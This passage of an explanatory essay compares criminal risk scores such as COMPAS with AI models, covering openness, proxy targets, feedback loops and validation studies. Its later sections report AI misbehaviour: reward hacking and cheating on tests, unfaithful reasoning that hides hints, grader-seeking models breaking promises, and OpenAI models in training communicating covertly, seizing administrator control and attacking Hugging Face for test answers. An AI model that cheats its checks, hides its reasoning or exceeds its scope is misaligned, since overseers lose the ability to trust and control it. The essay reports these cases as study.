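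That undermines the 45 percent figure, but it doesn't show that race has no effect. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the effect of age from the scores and found that knowing a person's race barely helped to predict what was left. In the simplest of their four models, it reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

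This test could miss a real gap between groups, because accounting for the gap may improve predictions very little. Suppose that half the defendants are Black and half white, and that Black defendants score 0.2 points higher for reasons unrelated to the other factors in the model. Knowing race would then cut the typical error only from 0.573 to about 0.564. Yet 0.2 points is as large as the difference the fitted line gives for three or four years of age in young adults. The reconstruction therefore doesn't rule out a racial effect, though the regression doesn't establish one. ProPublica's comparison of error rates does not depend on the regression, but people still disagree about what that comparison means.

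An earlier version of the paper by Rudin and colleagues wrongly said that ProPublica had treated the effect of age as linear. The final version corrected this to say that ProPublica had grouped age into three bands. Any reader could check which description was right because ProPublica had published its data and code. Nobody outside Northpointe and its customers could check a description of COMPAS in the same way.

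### The case for readable models

Rudin and colleagues conclude from this episode that governments should insist on open formulas before they argue about which measure of fairness to apply. People can debate a formula's fairness more easily when they can read it. Openness is itself a kind of fairness, because it lets people check and contest the calculations that affect them.

They illustrate the first point with a fully public rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and no arrest for everyone else. Among people in Broward County who were not arrested again, this rule wrongly flags Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, because the Black defendants were younger on average. COMPAS has a larger gap. Anyone can see where the age rule's gap comes from and argue about whether a court should count youth against a defendant, but people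 first have to argue about what the COMPAS formula contains.

A readable formula would also help judges use the score sensibly. COMPAS leaves out the current charge, so a judge who wants to consider it, or a new drug treatment programme, has to adjust the score by hand. It is hard to know how much to adjust it without knowing how many points the person has already received for age or past arrests.

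Secret or complex tools don't seem to predict recidivism better than simple, open ones, so openness need not make predictions less accurate. Rudin and colleagues cite tests on several sets of criminal records, including Broward's, in which short rules matched complicated machine learning. One such rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using it, but readers can see at once that it treats young men differently from young women and can object. In the Loomis case, Abrahamson had similarly cited a four-factor model that did as well as COMPAS.

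Companies keep formulas secret for commercial reasons. An equivant executive quoted in Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* called the algorithms the key to the product and a core piece of the business. Rudin and colleagues accept that secrecy can reward a company for years of research, but argue that courts do not need to offer that reward because academics will build risk tools for free.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, responding for Northpointe, said that every agency using the tools already has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that this access does not extend to the person being scored. It also did not help much in the Loomis case, where the State's own lawyer could not explain the tool to the justices. Jackson and Mendoza also accused their critics of confusing secrecy with complexity, and they had a point.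 COMPAS is secret, but by the company's account it is a fairly simple model, a logistic regression, which is a standard method that a statistics student could follow.

The exchange did produce some progress. The company disclosed that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several. When they redid part of the analysis with arrests, the link between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer. This weakened their earlier suggestion that COMPAS might depend little on a person's record. They also reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect it from copying without keeping it secret.

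Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low violence scores. One person had a score of 1 despite a record of 22 arrests that included robbery with a deadly weapon. The researchers suspected typing errors, since nothing in the published formula cancels out past violence. But age can offset much of it, as in Northpointe's example of the 51-year-old who was in decile 3 despite five violent arrests. Secrecy keeps outsiders from telling whether a given low score is a mistake or the correct result of a formula that strongly favours older people.

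Openness alone does not prevent errors. In California, someone mistyped a man's criminal history into a much simpler tool, and after his release he killed a bystander, according to Rudin and colleagues. A short public formula makes such a mistake easier to find, if somebody checks. Chouldechova objected that a simple model may hide the bias in unrepresentative data just as well as a complicated one does. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a formula that adds points for arrests will look reasonable despite that bias.

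### What published weights reveal

Some developers of language models release their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This makes these models more open than COMPAS in one respect, because anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change one fact in a case file, and see whether the answer changes. Loomis could not run COMPAS himself, so he could not enter 11 arrests instead of 12 and compare the results.

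Weights alone do not reveal the training data or why the developers chose it. In a neural network, they are also very hard to interpret. In a points formula, the weight on age shows how much each year of age changes the score. A neural network weight has no such fixed meaning, because its effect depends on thousands of other values that change with every input. No single weight represents unemployment, for example. Testing altered inputs helps, but it only reveals the effects of changes that someone thinks to try.

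Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from these internal values. One of their basic tools is the probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from the values inside a larger one. The new last layer that Banerjee and colleagues added to their X-ray network was a probe. A probe cannot show whether the larger model uses the fact, so researchers also remove or replace some of the internal values while the model is running and check whether its answer changes.

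Researchers have to know which of a network's internal values to change before they can intervene. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They name each feature after reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly. The aim is to produce, after training, the kind of list of named factors that the makers of COMPAS wrote down beforehand. But the researchers' list is incomplete and they choose the names by judgment, so a feature labelled "crime" may also respond to something its label leaves out.

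Researchers can link such features into a partial account of how a model reached an answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how a Claude model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When the team replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a probe gives, because changing the supposed cause changed the result. However, the team got a satisfying account for only a minority of the prompts it tried, and these were short, whereas a parole transcript runs to many pages and an agent may take hundreds of steps.

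### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems like an easier way to get an explanation. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful even if it is sensible or leads to the right answer.

Anthropic's team traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

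Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic researchers ran this test on reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Some constructed an argument for the suggested answer instead.

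Written reasoning is still useful for following a complicated calculation, because a model may need to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem. It is less useful for ruling out a simple bias, which is what a defendant would most want to rule out. A hint about answer C or a prejudice about how a prisoner speaks needs no working out, so a model can use either without writing about it.

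### Simple models and language tasks

Rudin and colleagues' advice to use a readable model is practical for risk scores because one exists that predicts about as well as an opaque model. That similarity in accuracy may depend on the kind of data. Criminal records are short lists of facts, such as age and number of arrests, and once a simple rule uses the most predictive few, a more complicated model is little more accurate. GPT-5's result on parole hearings suggests that complicated models can gain more accuracy from transcripts, although the sample was small.

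For most other tasks people give to language models, no simple substitute exists. Nobody has written a points formula that can summarise a contract or repair software, so requiring that people be able to read the whole model would in practice rule out using AI for these tasks. Ruling out AI could be reasonable for sentencing, but few people would do so for software repair.

People can sometimes make a decision possible to follow even when they can't interpret the model involved. A parole board could have a language model pull specific facts from a transcript, such as whether a prisoner has a job offer, and then score them with a published formula. The prisoner could check each fact against the transcript, though the board could no longer consider anything the formula leaves out. Similarly, a company can ask an AI agent to write an ordinary program for a routine task and have its engineers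 read the program before anyone runs it.

An agent that must respond to new situations at every step cannot hand over a finished program in this way, but its operators can still write readable rules about what it may do. A ban on deleting files without approval, for example, works whether or not anyone can explain why the agent tried to delete a file.

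## Arrest as a stand-in for crime, reward as a stand-in for intent

A formula that anyone can read may still predict the wrong thing. Risk tools predict arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend on where police look as well as on who offends. The tools therefore fall short of the Partnership on AI's rule that data must measure the intended variable. Similarly, developers of language models have no direct measure of what people want, so they train on ratings and test results instead.

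### Equal offending, unequal arrests

A hypothetical county releases 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, 60 percent of people under 25 and 20 percent of older people commit a new offence within two years. Police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest half of those who reoffend in group A but only a quarter in group B.

| Invented example | People | Reoffend | Arrested again | Predicted chance of arrest |
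|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A, under 25 | 500 | 300 | 150 | 30% |
| Group A, 25 and over | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10% |
| Group B, under 25 | 500 | 300 | 75 | 15% |
| Group B, 25 and over | 500 | 100 | 25 | 5% |

A developer who fits a score to these arrests will get the scores in the last column. The score is perfectly calibrated, since police arrest exactly 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent, and the same match holds in every other row. Yet it makes young people in group A look twice as risky as young people in group B, who offend just as often. If judges detain everyone who scores above 20 percent, only young people from group A go to jail.

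A formula that leaves out group membership would still reflect much of this difference if it counted prior arrests, which came from the same patrols. Counting them would also make the problem harder to notice, because prior arrests would predict new arrests well and the score would look accurate.

Arrests are a better measure of some crimes than of others. Victims often report robberies, whereas police mostly find drug possession by stopping and searching people. A tool that predicts violent arrests, as one part of the PSA does, should therefore depend less on patrol patterns than a tool that counts any new charge. But violent arrests are rarer, so developers have fewer cases to learn from. And when two racial groups have different arrest rates, nobody can tell from court records alone how much of the gap comes from offending and how much from policing.

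*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a well-known medical case with the same structure, in which a widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their health needs. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated by race, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Researchers could discover this because medical records gave them a second measure of illness, whereas courts have no comparable second measure of crime.

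### Outcomes nobody sees

Even a perfect record of crime would not show whether someone detained before trial would have come back to court or committed an offence if released. Developers can therefore train and test a bail algorithm only on people whom judges released.

Researchers could assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same age and record. But a judge also sees things that aren't recorded in the data, such as a defendant's family in the courtroom or a threat made during the hearing. If judges use that information well, the people they detain are riskier than their records suggest, and an algorithm that recommends releasing them will appear to perform better than it would in practice.

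*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by comparing bail judges in New York City. Cases reach them more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others.

In a made-up example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 miss court. Researchers use an algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then remove the 100 riskiest from the count, as if they had been detained. If 30 of those 100 had missed court, the remaining 800 include 60 who did, which is 12 fewer than among the 800 the strict judge released. The researchers know whether each of the 900 missed court because all of them were actually released.

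The method's design lets it show how an algorithm would detain more people than a lenient judge does, but not what would happen to the 100 people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, because New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk of flight. A missed court date is in one way a better target than an arrest, because the court records it directly and it depends little on police patrols.

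The choice of target still complicates the comparison with judges. A judge may detain someone who would probably return to court because that person seems dangerous, and an algorithm scored on missed court dates would count the decision as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that violent crime would fall too. Their result is good evidence that judges predict imperfectly. A later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, reported by Courthouse News, also supports this conclusion. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

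*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used the same near-random assignment to study race. The more defendants a judge releases, the closer the misconduct rate among those released comes to the rate for all defendants. The paper follows that trend across judges to estimate the average risk in each racial group, including people in jail. It concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges' decisions rather than differences in risk. The method accounts for the missing outcomes, but if misconduct includes new arrests, it can't remove the effect of policing on those arrests.

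### Language models asked to choose a target

Analysts now ask language models to build prediction tools, so a model may select what to predict. Zhang and Coston tested whether models detect that past decisions have changed the outcomes in the data. In one of their examples, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they don't investigate. But the records include many children whose families received an investigation and services, which may have made some of them safer. A tool trained on all the records may therefore rate the children whom services helped most as low risk, and staff may stop investigating cases like theirs.

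In symbols, let X be the facts about a case, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome without any intervention. The hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without intervention for cases with those facts. Training on every record gives E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever staff happened to do. The simplest repair is to train only on cases in which staff did not intervene:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, no intervention]

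This equation holds only if, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to intervene was unrelated to how the case would have turned out without intervention. Every type of case must also include some in which staff did not intervene. Bail data probably fails the first condition, since judges act on information the database leaves out.

The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic descriptions of child welfare, healthcare and job training data and asked them to write code. Some prompts gave no hint about the problem, while others explained in plain language how the intervention affected outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity.

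| | Earlier models, no hint | Newer models, no hint | Earlier models, context explained | Newer models, context explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could clearly do the task when given a plain description of the setting, without any formula. But they often failed to do it when nobody raised the issue. The job training dataset was probably easier because economists have studied it for decades, and their work may have been in the models' training data.

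With no hint, 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare answers acknowledged the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code. Most of these answers warned the reader that the predictions did not describe risk without services. When earlier models received the context, 8 percent of their answers either claimed to estimate the right outcome when the code did not, or described the code inaccurately.

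A model that predicts the recorded outcome isn't cheating. It is using the target available in the data, as the developers of risk tools did with arrests. A careful analyst could notice that the target is wrong, but Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts picked whichever outcome measure their AI agent had been randomly told to favour. A legislature that objects to arrest as a target may soon have to ask whether any person chose it.

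### Predictions that change the data

When officials act on an algorithm's predictions, they change the records that developers use to build its next version. The clearest case is a police department that uses recorded crime to decide where to patrol.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, and police happen to start with 60 patrol shifts a month in district A and 40 in district B. They record one offence for every two shifts, or 30 in A and 20 in B. If the department then divides its shifts in proportion to recorded crime, A gets 60 and B gets 40 again. The records will keep matching the original split indefinitely, even though the districts have equal crime. If the department instead moves ten shifts a month to whichever district has more recorded crime, B will have no patrols after four months, and therefore no recorded crime.

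Reports from the public weaken the loop. If residents of each district also report 40 offences a month, the totals become 70 and 60, and a proportional split gives A about 54 shifts, then about 52 the next month. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that police find by looking for them, and arrest is also the poorest proxy for those offences.

A reoffending score rates people instead of places, but it can produce a similar loop. Agencies supervise people with higher scores more closely, and closer supervision uncovers more violations. Because COMPAS counts arrests, each new arrest can also raise the person's next score. But if a high score leads to drug treatment that works, the person isn't arrested and the original prediction looks wrong.

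Bail recommendations also affect which outcomes are observed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Each extra release adds an outcome to the data that would otherwise be missing, so a developer who retrains a tool uses data partly shaped by the earlier version's recommendations.

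Language models can also have loops of this kind. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had built a reward model, a network that scores answers during training, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that this reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train new models, so each round of training strengthened a habit that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

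### When a measure becomes a target

The goblins illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal reasonably well may stop doing so once people or machines work to raise it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes the law as optimisation breaking the relationship between a proxy and the underlying goal.

Part of this follows from simple statistics. Suppose that a person's rating of an answer equals its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally, each following a bell curve around zero. The expected quality of an answer with a given rating is then:

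expected quality = rating × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. An answer with a rating of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and the other point is luck. If a developer searches through many more answers and finds one with a rating of 6, its expected quality is 3. The expected quality is higher than before, but the rating now overstates it by 3 points instead of 1.

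In this example, searching harder still improves the answers. Searching harder can make answers worse if the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, a model can gain more by sounding sure than by checking its facts. Großmann cites work from 2022 proving that raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. He also cites a 2023 experiment in which stronger optimisation first improved results on a more trusted measure and then worsened them.

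Risk scores came under much less of this pressure. Their developers also optimised, by choosing the weights that best predicted arrests, but a formula with six inputs leaves little room to exploit the difference between arrest and crime. Biased arrests shift its predictions by an amount that stays the same however often courts use it, unless the people around it change what they do.

### Reward hacking by agents

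Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Anthropic uses the term specification gaming for an AI that satisfies the letter but not the spirit of its training. Rogero describes two early cases. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race, and a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had picked the ball up. These programs found their strategies by trial and error and could not have described them.

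Current AI agents can plan in words how to exploit a reward. A developer who wants working software may reward an agent for passing automated tests, and the agent can pass by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. Telling it not to may have little effect. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a model that reward hacked in 80 percent of attempts at one task. The rate was still 80 percent when METR included "Please do not cheat" in the prompt, and it rose to 95 percent when METR asked the model to use methods that the designer likely intended.

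According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. The rate varied by model, from 12.6 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to give two examples. The institute counted an action as cheating if it served the task's goal but was out of scope or explicitly forbidden.

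The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, measures cheating on more ordinary work. Gray Swan takes the share of runs in which an agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest figure was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

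That example stretches the idea of reward hacking, since careless deletion isn't quite the same as fooling a grader. Gray Swan's rates also can't be compared directly with the institute's, because the tasks and definitions differ. Still, the range of rates is hard to reconcile with the view that all capable agents cheat heavily. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Stronger models cheated less on one coding benchmark but more in two other studies, except for GPT models in one of those studies and Claude models in the other. A model might also cheat less because it notices it is being tested, so the 0.8 percent rate may not hold in everyday use.

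The clearest trend is toward more elaborate cheating. Over more than two months in 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then patched the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find answers to the tests they were taking. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

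Training can also strengthen the tendency, since a successful hack earns the reward. Developers can make tests harder to exploit, which generally reduces cheating. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that exploiting the test is allowed, so that a model that cheats at least isn't learning to disobey. Or they can monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. But if they also penalise the model for what the monitor finds, the monitor becomes another measure to satisfy, and the model may learn to hide its cheating rather than stop. After its own models' misconduct in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

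### The right reward and the wrong goal

Better rewards would not solve everything, because a model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a video game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent earned the same reward for running right as for seeking the coin, and it learned to run right. If somebody moves the coin, the agent still gets through the level skilfully but runs past the coin.

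The designers of that game had rewarded exactly what they wanted, so improving the reward would not have helped. They needed levels with the coin in different places. Prediction tools can fail in a similar way. A network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the coin game. That seems the better comparison, because the labels were right and the network relied on a clue that happened to match them.

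Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied a wrong goal that matters especially for alignment. A model may learn to do whatever seems to be rewarded by its grader, even when users or developers want something else. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

To measure this tendency, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. The first copy read that graders reward one style of Python code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers a second style. The second copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers subtracted one rate from the other:

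grader gap = rate of style 1 when the grader prefers it − rate of style 1 when the other authority prefers it

A model that ignores both parties writes the same code in each case, so its gap is zero. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. Because both copies read about both styles, the comparison also separates obeying the grader from having read a lot about one style.

The gap grew as training went on in a version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. It also rose from 33 to 86 points in an open model after Redwood Research, a safety research group, trained that model to reward hack. More worryingly, the same method showed that late in training, whether o3 broke a promise to its supervisor depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Such a model could behave well throughout testing and badly once it believed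 nobody was grading it.

### Gaming the old scores

Unlike a fixed risk score, a trained agent can search for ways to raise its own measure of success. COMPAS was judged by how well its scores matched later arrests, and the formula could not arrange an arrest or change a court file to improve the match. A language model's weights are usually fixed in use too, but training has already selected behaviour that scores well, and an agent can look for new tricks during a task. The access people give a model also matters. GPT-5 can only give an answer when it reads a parole transcript, but with access to the parole database it could alter the records.

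The people around a risk score, however, could search for ways to change the result, and had reasons to. A prisoner who wants parole has an incentive to say that he would succeed in a good job, so Northpointe included questions to catch dishonest answers. Officials had more power over the result than prisoners did, because they could override a score or move the cut-off. A county with a full jail could immediately reduce its number of high-risk defendants by raising its cut-off for violence, even though no one had become less dangerous.

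Some of this flexibility was legitimate. An officer who overrides a score because a defendant has just found a stable home may be correcting the proxy, while one who does it to reduce a caseload is gaming it, and the two overrides may look identical in the file. Judges could also use a tool to protect themselves from blame. Albright's results are consistent with judges following lenient recommendations partly because they can point to the recommendation if the person they release is arrested for violence. They are then trying to avoid public blame, which is a poor proxy for good decisions because nobody blames a judge for jailing someone who would have done no harm.

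Courts and police could therefore drift from their purpose even though the formula did not change. In that respect, they resemble an AI system in training more than the formula does. But people usually distort a score one case at a time, and they can be questioned about it under oath. A trick that raises an AI model's reward can spread to every copy of the model, and the developer may not learn of it until it causes a failure.

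One defence used by developers of risk tools still works in part for AI agents. The PSA relies on age and official records, which a defendant cannot change. Developers of AI agents can similarly keep the tests and the correct answers where the agent cannot reach them, but this protection is less secure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went looking for the answers outside the system that was supposed to contain them.

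## Judging a system by its outputs

People can test a formula without reading it. They record its scores, wait two years, and count how many of the people it scored were arrested again. ProPublica tested COMPAS this way while Northpointe kept the weights secret. The method depends on the system working the same way whether or not anyone is checking, which is not true of AI agents that search for the answers to their own tests.

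### Score, wait, compare

Researchers call this check a validation study. It requires each person's score from before the outcome, a fixed follow-up period, and records of new arrests. Someone in jail has little chance to commit a new offence in the community, so ProPublica did not count time in custody as follow-up time in its model of 10,314 defendants.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of people whose label matched what happened. In ProPublica's file of 7,214 people, COMPAS was right about 2,681 people with low scores and 2,035 with higher ones, or 65.4 percent of the total. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54.9 percent of the time. Barenstein showed that 998 of the reoffenders did not belong in the file. Without them, that prediction is right 63.8 percent of the time, and COMPAS is right about 66 percent of the time.

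AUC avoids this problem because it measures ranking. Many pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender have equal scores, so researchers count each tie as half:

AUC = chance that the reoffender has the higher score + half the chance that the scores are equal

In the Broward file, 62.6 percent of people who reoffended and 32.3 percent of those who did not had the higher-risk label. In a random pair of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the reoffender therefore has the higher label 42 percent of the time (0.626 × 0.677), the lower label 12 percent of the time, and the same label the other 46 percent. Adding half the ties to the correctly ordered pairs gives an AUC of 0.65. The calculation does not use the share of people who reoffend, so Barenstein's correction hardly changes the AUC.

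ProPublica reported concordance, a measure closely related to AUC that also accounts for how soon people reoffend. It was 63.6 percent using the labels low, medium and high, and 66.4 percent using all ten deciles, which produce fewer ties. Northpointe had reported 68 percent in its own earlier study, where it gave a rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory and one between 0.60 and 0.70 shows low to moderate accuracy. All three concordance figures fall short of 0.70, but equivant maintained in 2018 that a growing number of independent studies had found that COMPAS matched that standard.

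The difference between an AUC of 0.64 and one of 0.70 matters less than the dispute over it suggests, because at either figure at least three pairs in ten are tied or in the wrong order. AUC also doesn't measure how often a high score is right. The concordance for violent crime was 65.1 percent, about the same as for crime in general, yet only 20 percent of the people COMPAS marked as risks for violence had a new violent charge. Violent rearrest is rare, so even a formula that ranks people fairly well will mostly flag people who are not arrested for violence.

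### Tests run by the developers

Before 2016 there was little other evidence to compare with these numbers. In *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings in the United States*, Desmarais and Singh (2013) searched four decades of research on 19 tools that American corrections agencies used and found 53 studies covering 72 separate samples of offenders. Most tools had been evaluated in only one or two American studies.

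A tool's own developers had studied 22 of the 72 samples, or 31 percent. For several tools, including a family from Ohio, every study came from the developers, but outsiders had studied two of the three COMPAS samples. A developer can run an honest study and still get a flattering result, because a formula usually performs best on people like those used to build it, and the developer chooses the place, the outcome and the measure.

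The choice of measure alone could determine a tool's rating. Desmarais and Singh graded each tool from poor to excellent on several common statistics, and COMPAS was good by AUC, fair by a correlation and poor by an odds ratio. No American study had checked whether its low, medium and high labels predicted reoffending, although many officials used those labels. Only two of the 53 studies tested whether two assessors would give the same person the same score, a serious omission for a questionnaire that relies on interviews.

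### Untrained people against COMPAS

A court could not learn from any of this research whether COMPAS predicted better than a person would. Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth College, looked for proof that it did and found none, so she and the computer scientist Hany Farid ran an experiment.

Four hundred people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's file. Each participant read 50 short descriptions, and 20 participants judged each defendant, according to Bansak's *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (2018). Each description gave seven facts, covering age, sex, the current charge and past offences. Participants guessed whether the person would commit another crime within two years and then learned whether they were right. Everyone earned $1, and those who were right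 more than 65 percent of the time earned another $5.

Individuals were right 63 percent of the time on average, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). When Dressel and Farid pooled the 20 answers about each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 percent, against 65.2 percent for COMPAS, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also built a formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions, and it was right about 67 percent of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS.

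The pooled crowd and COMPAS gave the same answer for only 69.2 percent of the defendants, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The three percentages together determine how the 1,000 cases divide:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crowd right | 507 | 163 |
| Crowd wrong | 145 | 185 |

Two methods with nearly the same accuracy gave opposite predictions for 308 people. A county choosing on accuracy would have little reason to prefer either method, but its choice could determine whether those defendants were released.

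### The replies

COMPAS's maker, equivant, was the first to respond. It objected to the figure of 137 inputs and suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their two-factor formula on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. It also argued that crowds are good predictors, so matching a crowd's accuracy confirmed that COMPAS worked. That may be true, but a county would still need a reason to buy COMPAS and interview people for up to an hour if two facts from a court file predict as well.

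*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, a longer reply by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, appeared in September 2018. Four of the eight worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, and none had ties to Northpointe. They argued that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. A real case file contains family troubles, a victim's statement, health problems and much else that may mislead a judge, whereas the participants saw only a few facts known to predict reoffending. The participants also received feedback after every answer, so they could learn as they went, but judges rarely find out what happened to the people they sentenced.

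One of their weaker objections is that participants might have looked up the best predictors of crime online to win the $5 bonus, which is possible but seems unlikely for so little money. Their stronger point is that COMPAS beat the average individual by a small but statistically significant margin. The individual average is the fairer comparison because a court normally has one judge, not 20 whose answers it can pool.

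Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. On the original data, they nearly reproduced the original result. Participants were right 64 percent of the time with feedback and 62 percent without it, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, so feedback made little difference there. They also built a simple formula from 6,214 other people in the Broward file, and it predicted correctly for 68 percent of the original 1,000. This largely rules out the possibility that short formulas only looked good because researchers tested them on their own training data, although all the data still came from one county.

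The result changed when the researchers asked about violent crime, for which 11 percent of the defendants were arrested again. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people with feedback 83 percent, and people without it only 60 percent. Participants predicted far too many violent crime arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these were. COMPAS looks impressive in this comparison mainly because the people did so badly. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, predicting no violence for anyone would also have been right 89 percent of the time.

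Their better evidence concerns how well people rank risk. They used data from the LSI-R, a questionnaire that scores ten areas of a person's life, and gave some participants a description of all ten. In one group of probationers, 9 percent returned to custody. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from a random half. The half that the LSI-R ranked riskiest included 74 percent, and a statistical model reached 80 percent. Extra information improved the model's ranking but made little difference to the participants' ranking.

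Scientific American reported that the researchers who ran the 2018 experiment contested these findings, but the two sets of results are compatible. People can match a formula's accuracy when someone has picked out a few strong clues for them and about half the defendants reoffend. They do worse than the formula when reoffending is rare and the file contains many details. A courtroom is closer to the second situation, so the experiments favour formulas over unaided judgment, but they do not show that a court needs a long or secret formula.

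### Equally accurate models in Catalonia

A formula and a crowd disagreed about the 308 defendants, but formulas of the same type can also disagree with each other. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to assign a low, medium or high risk level, which staff and courts consider when deciding on parole and prison conditions.

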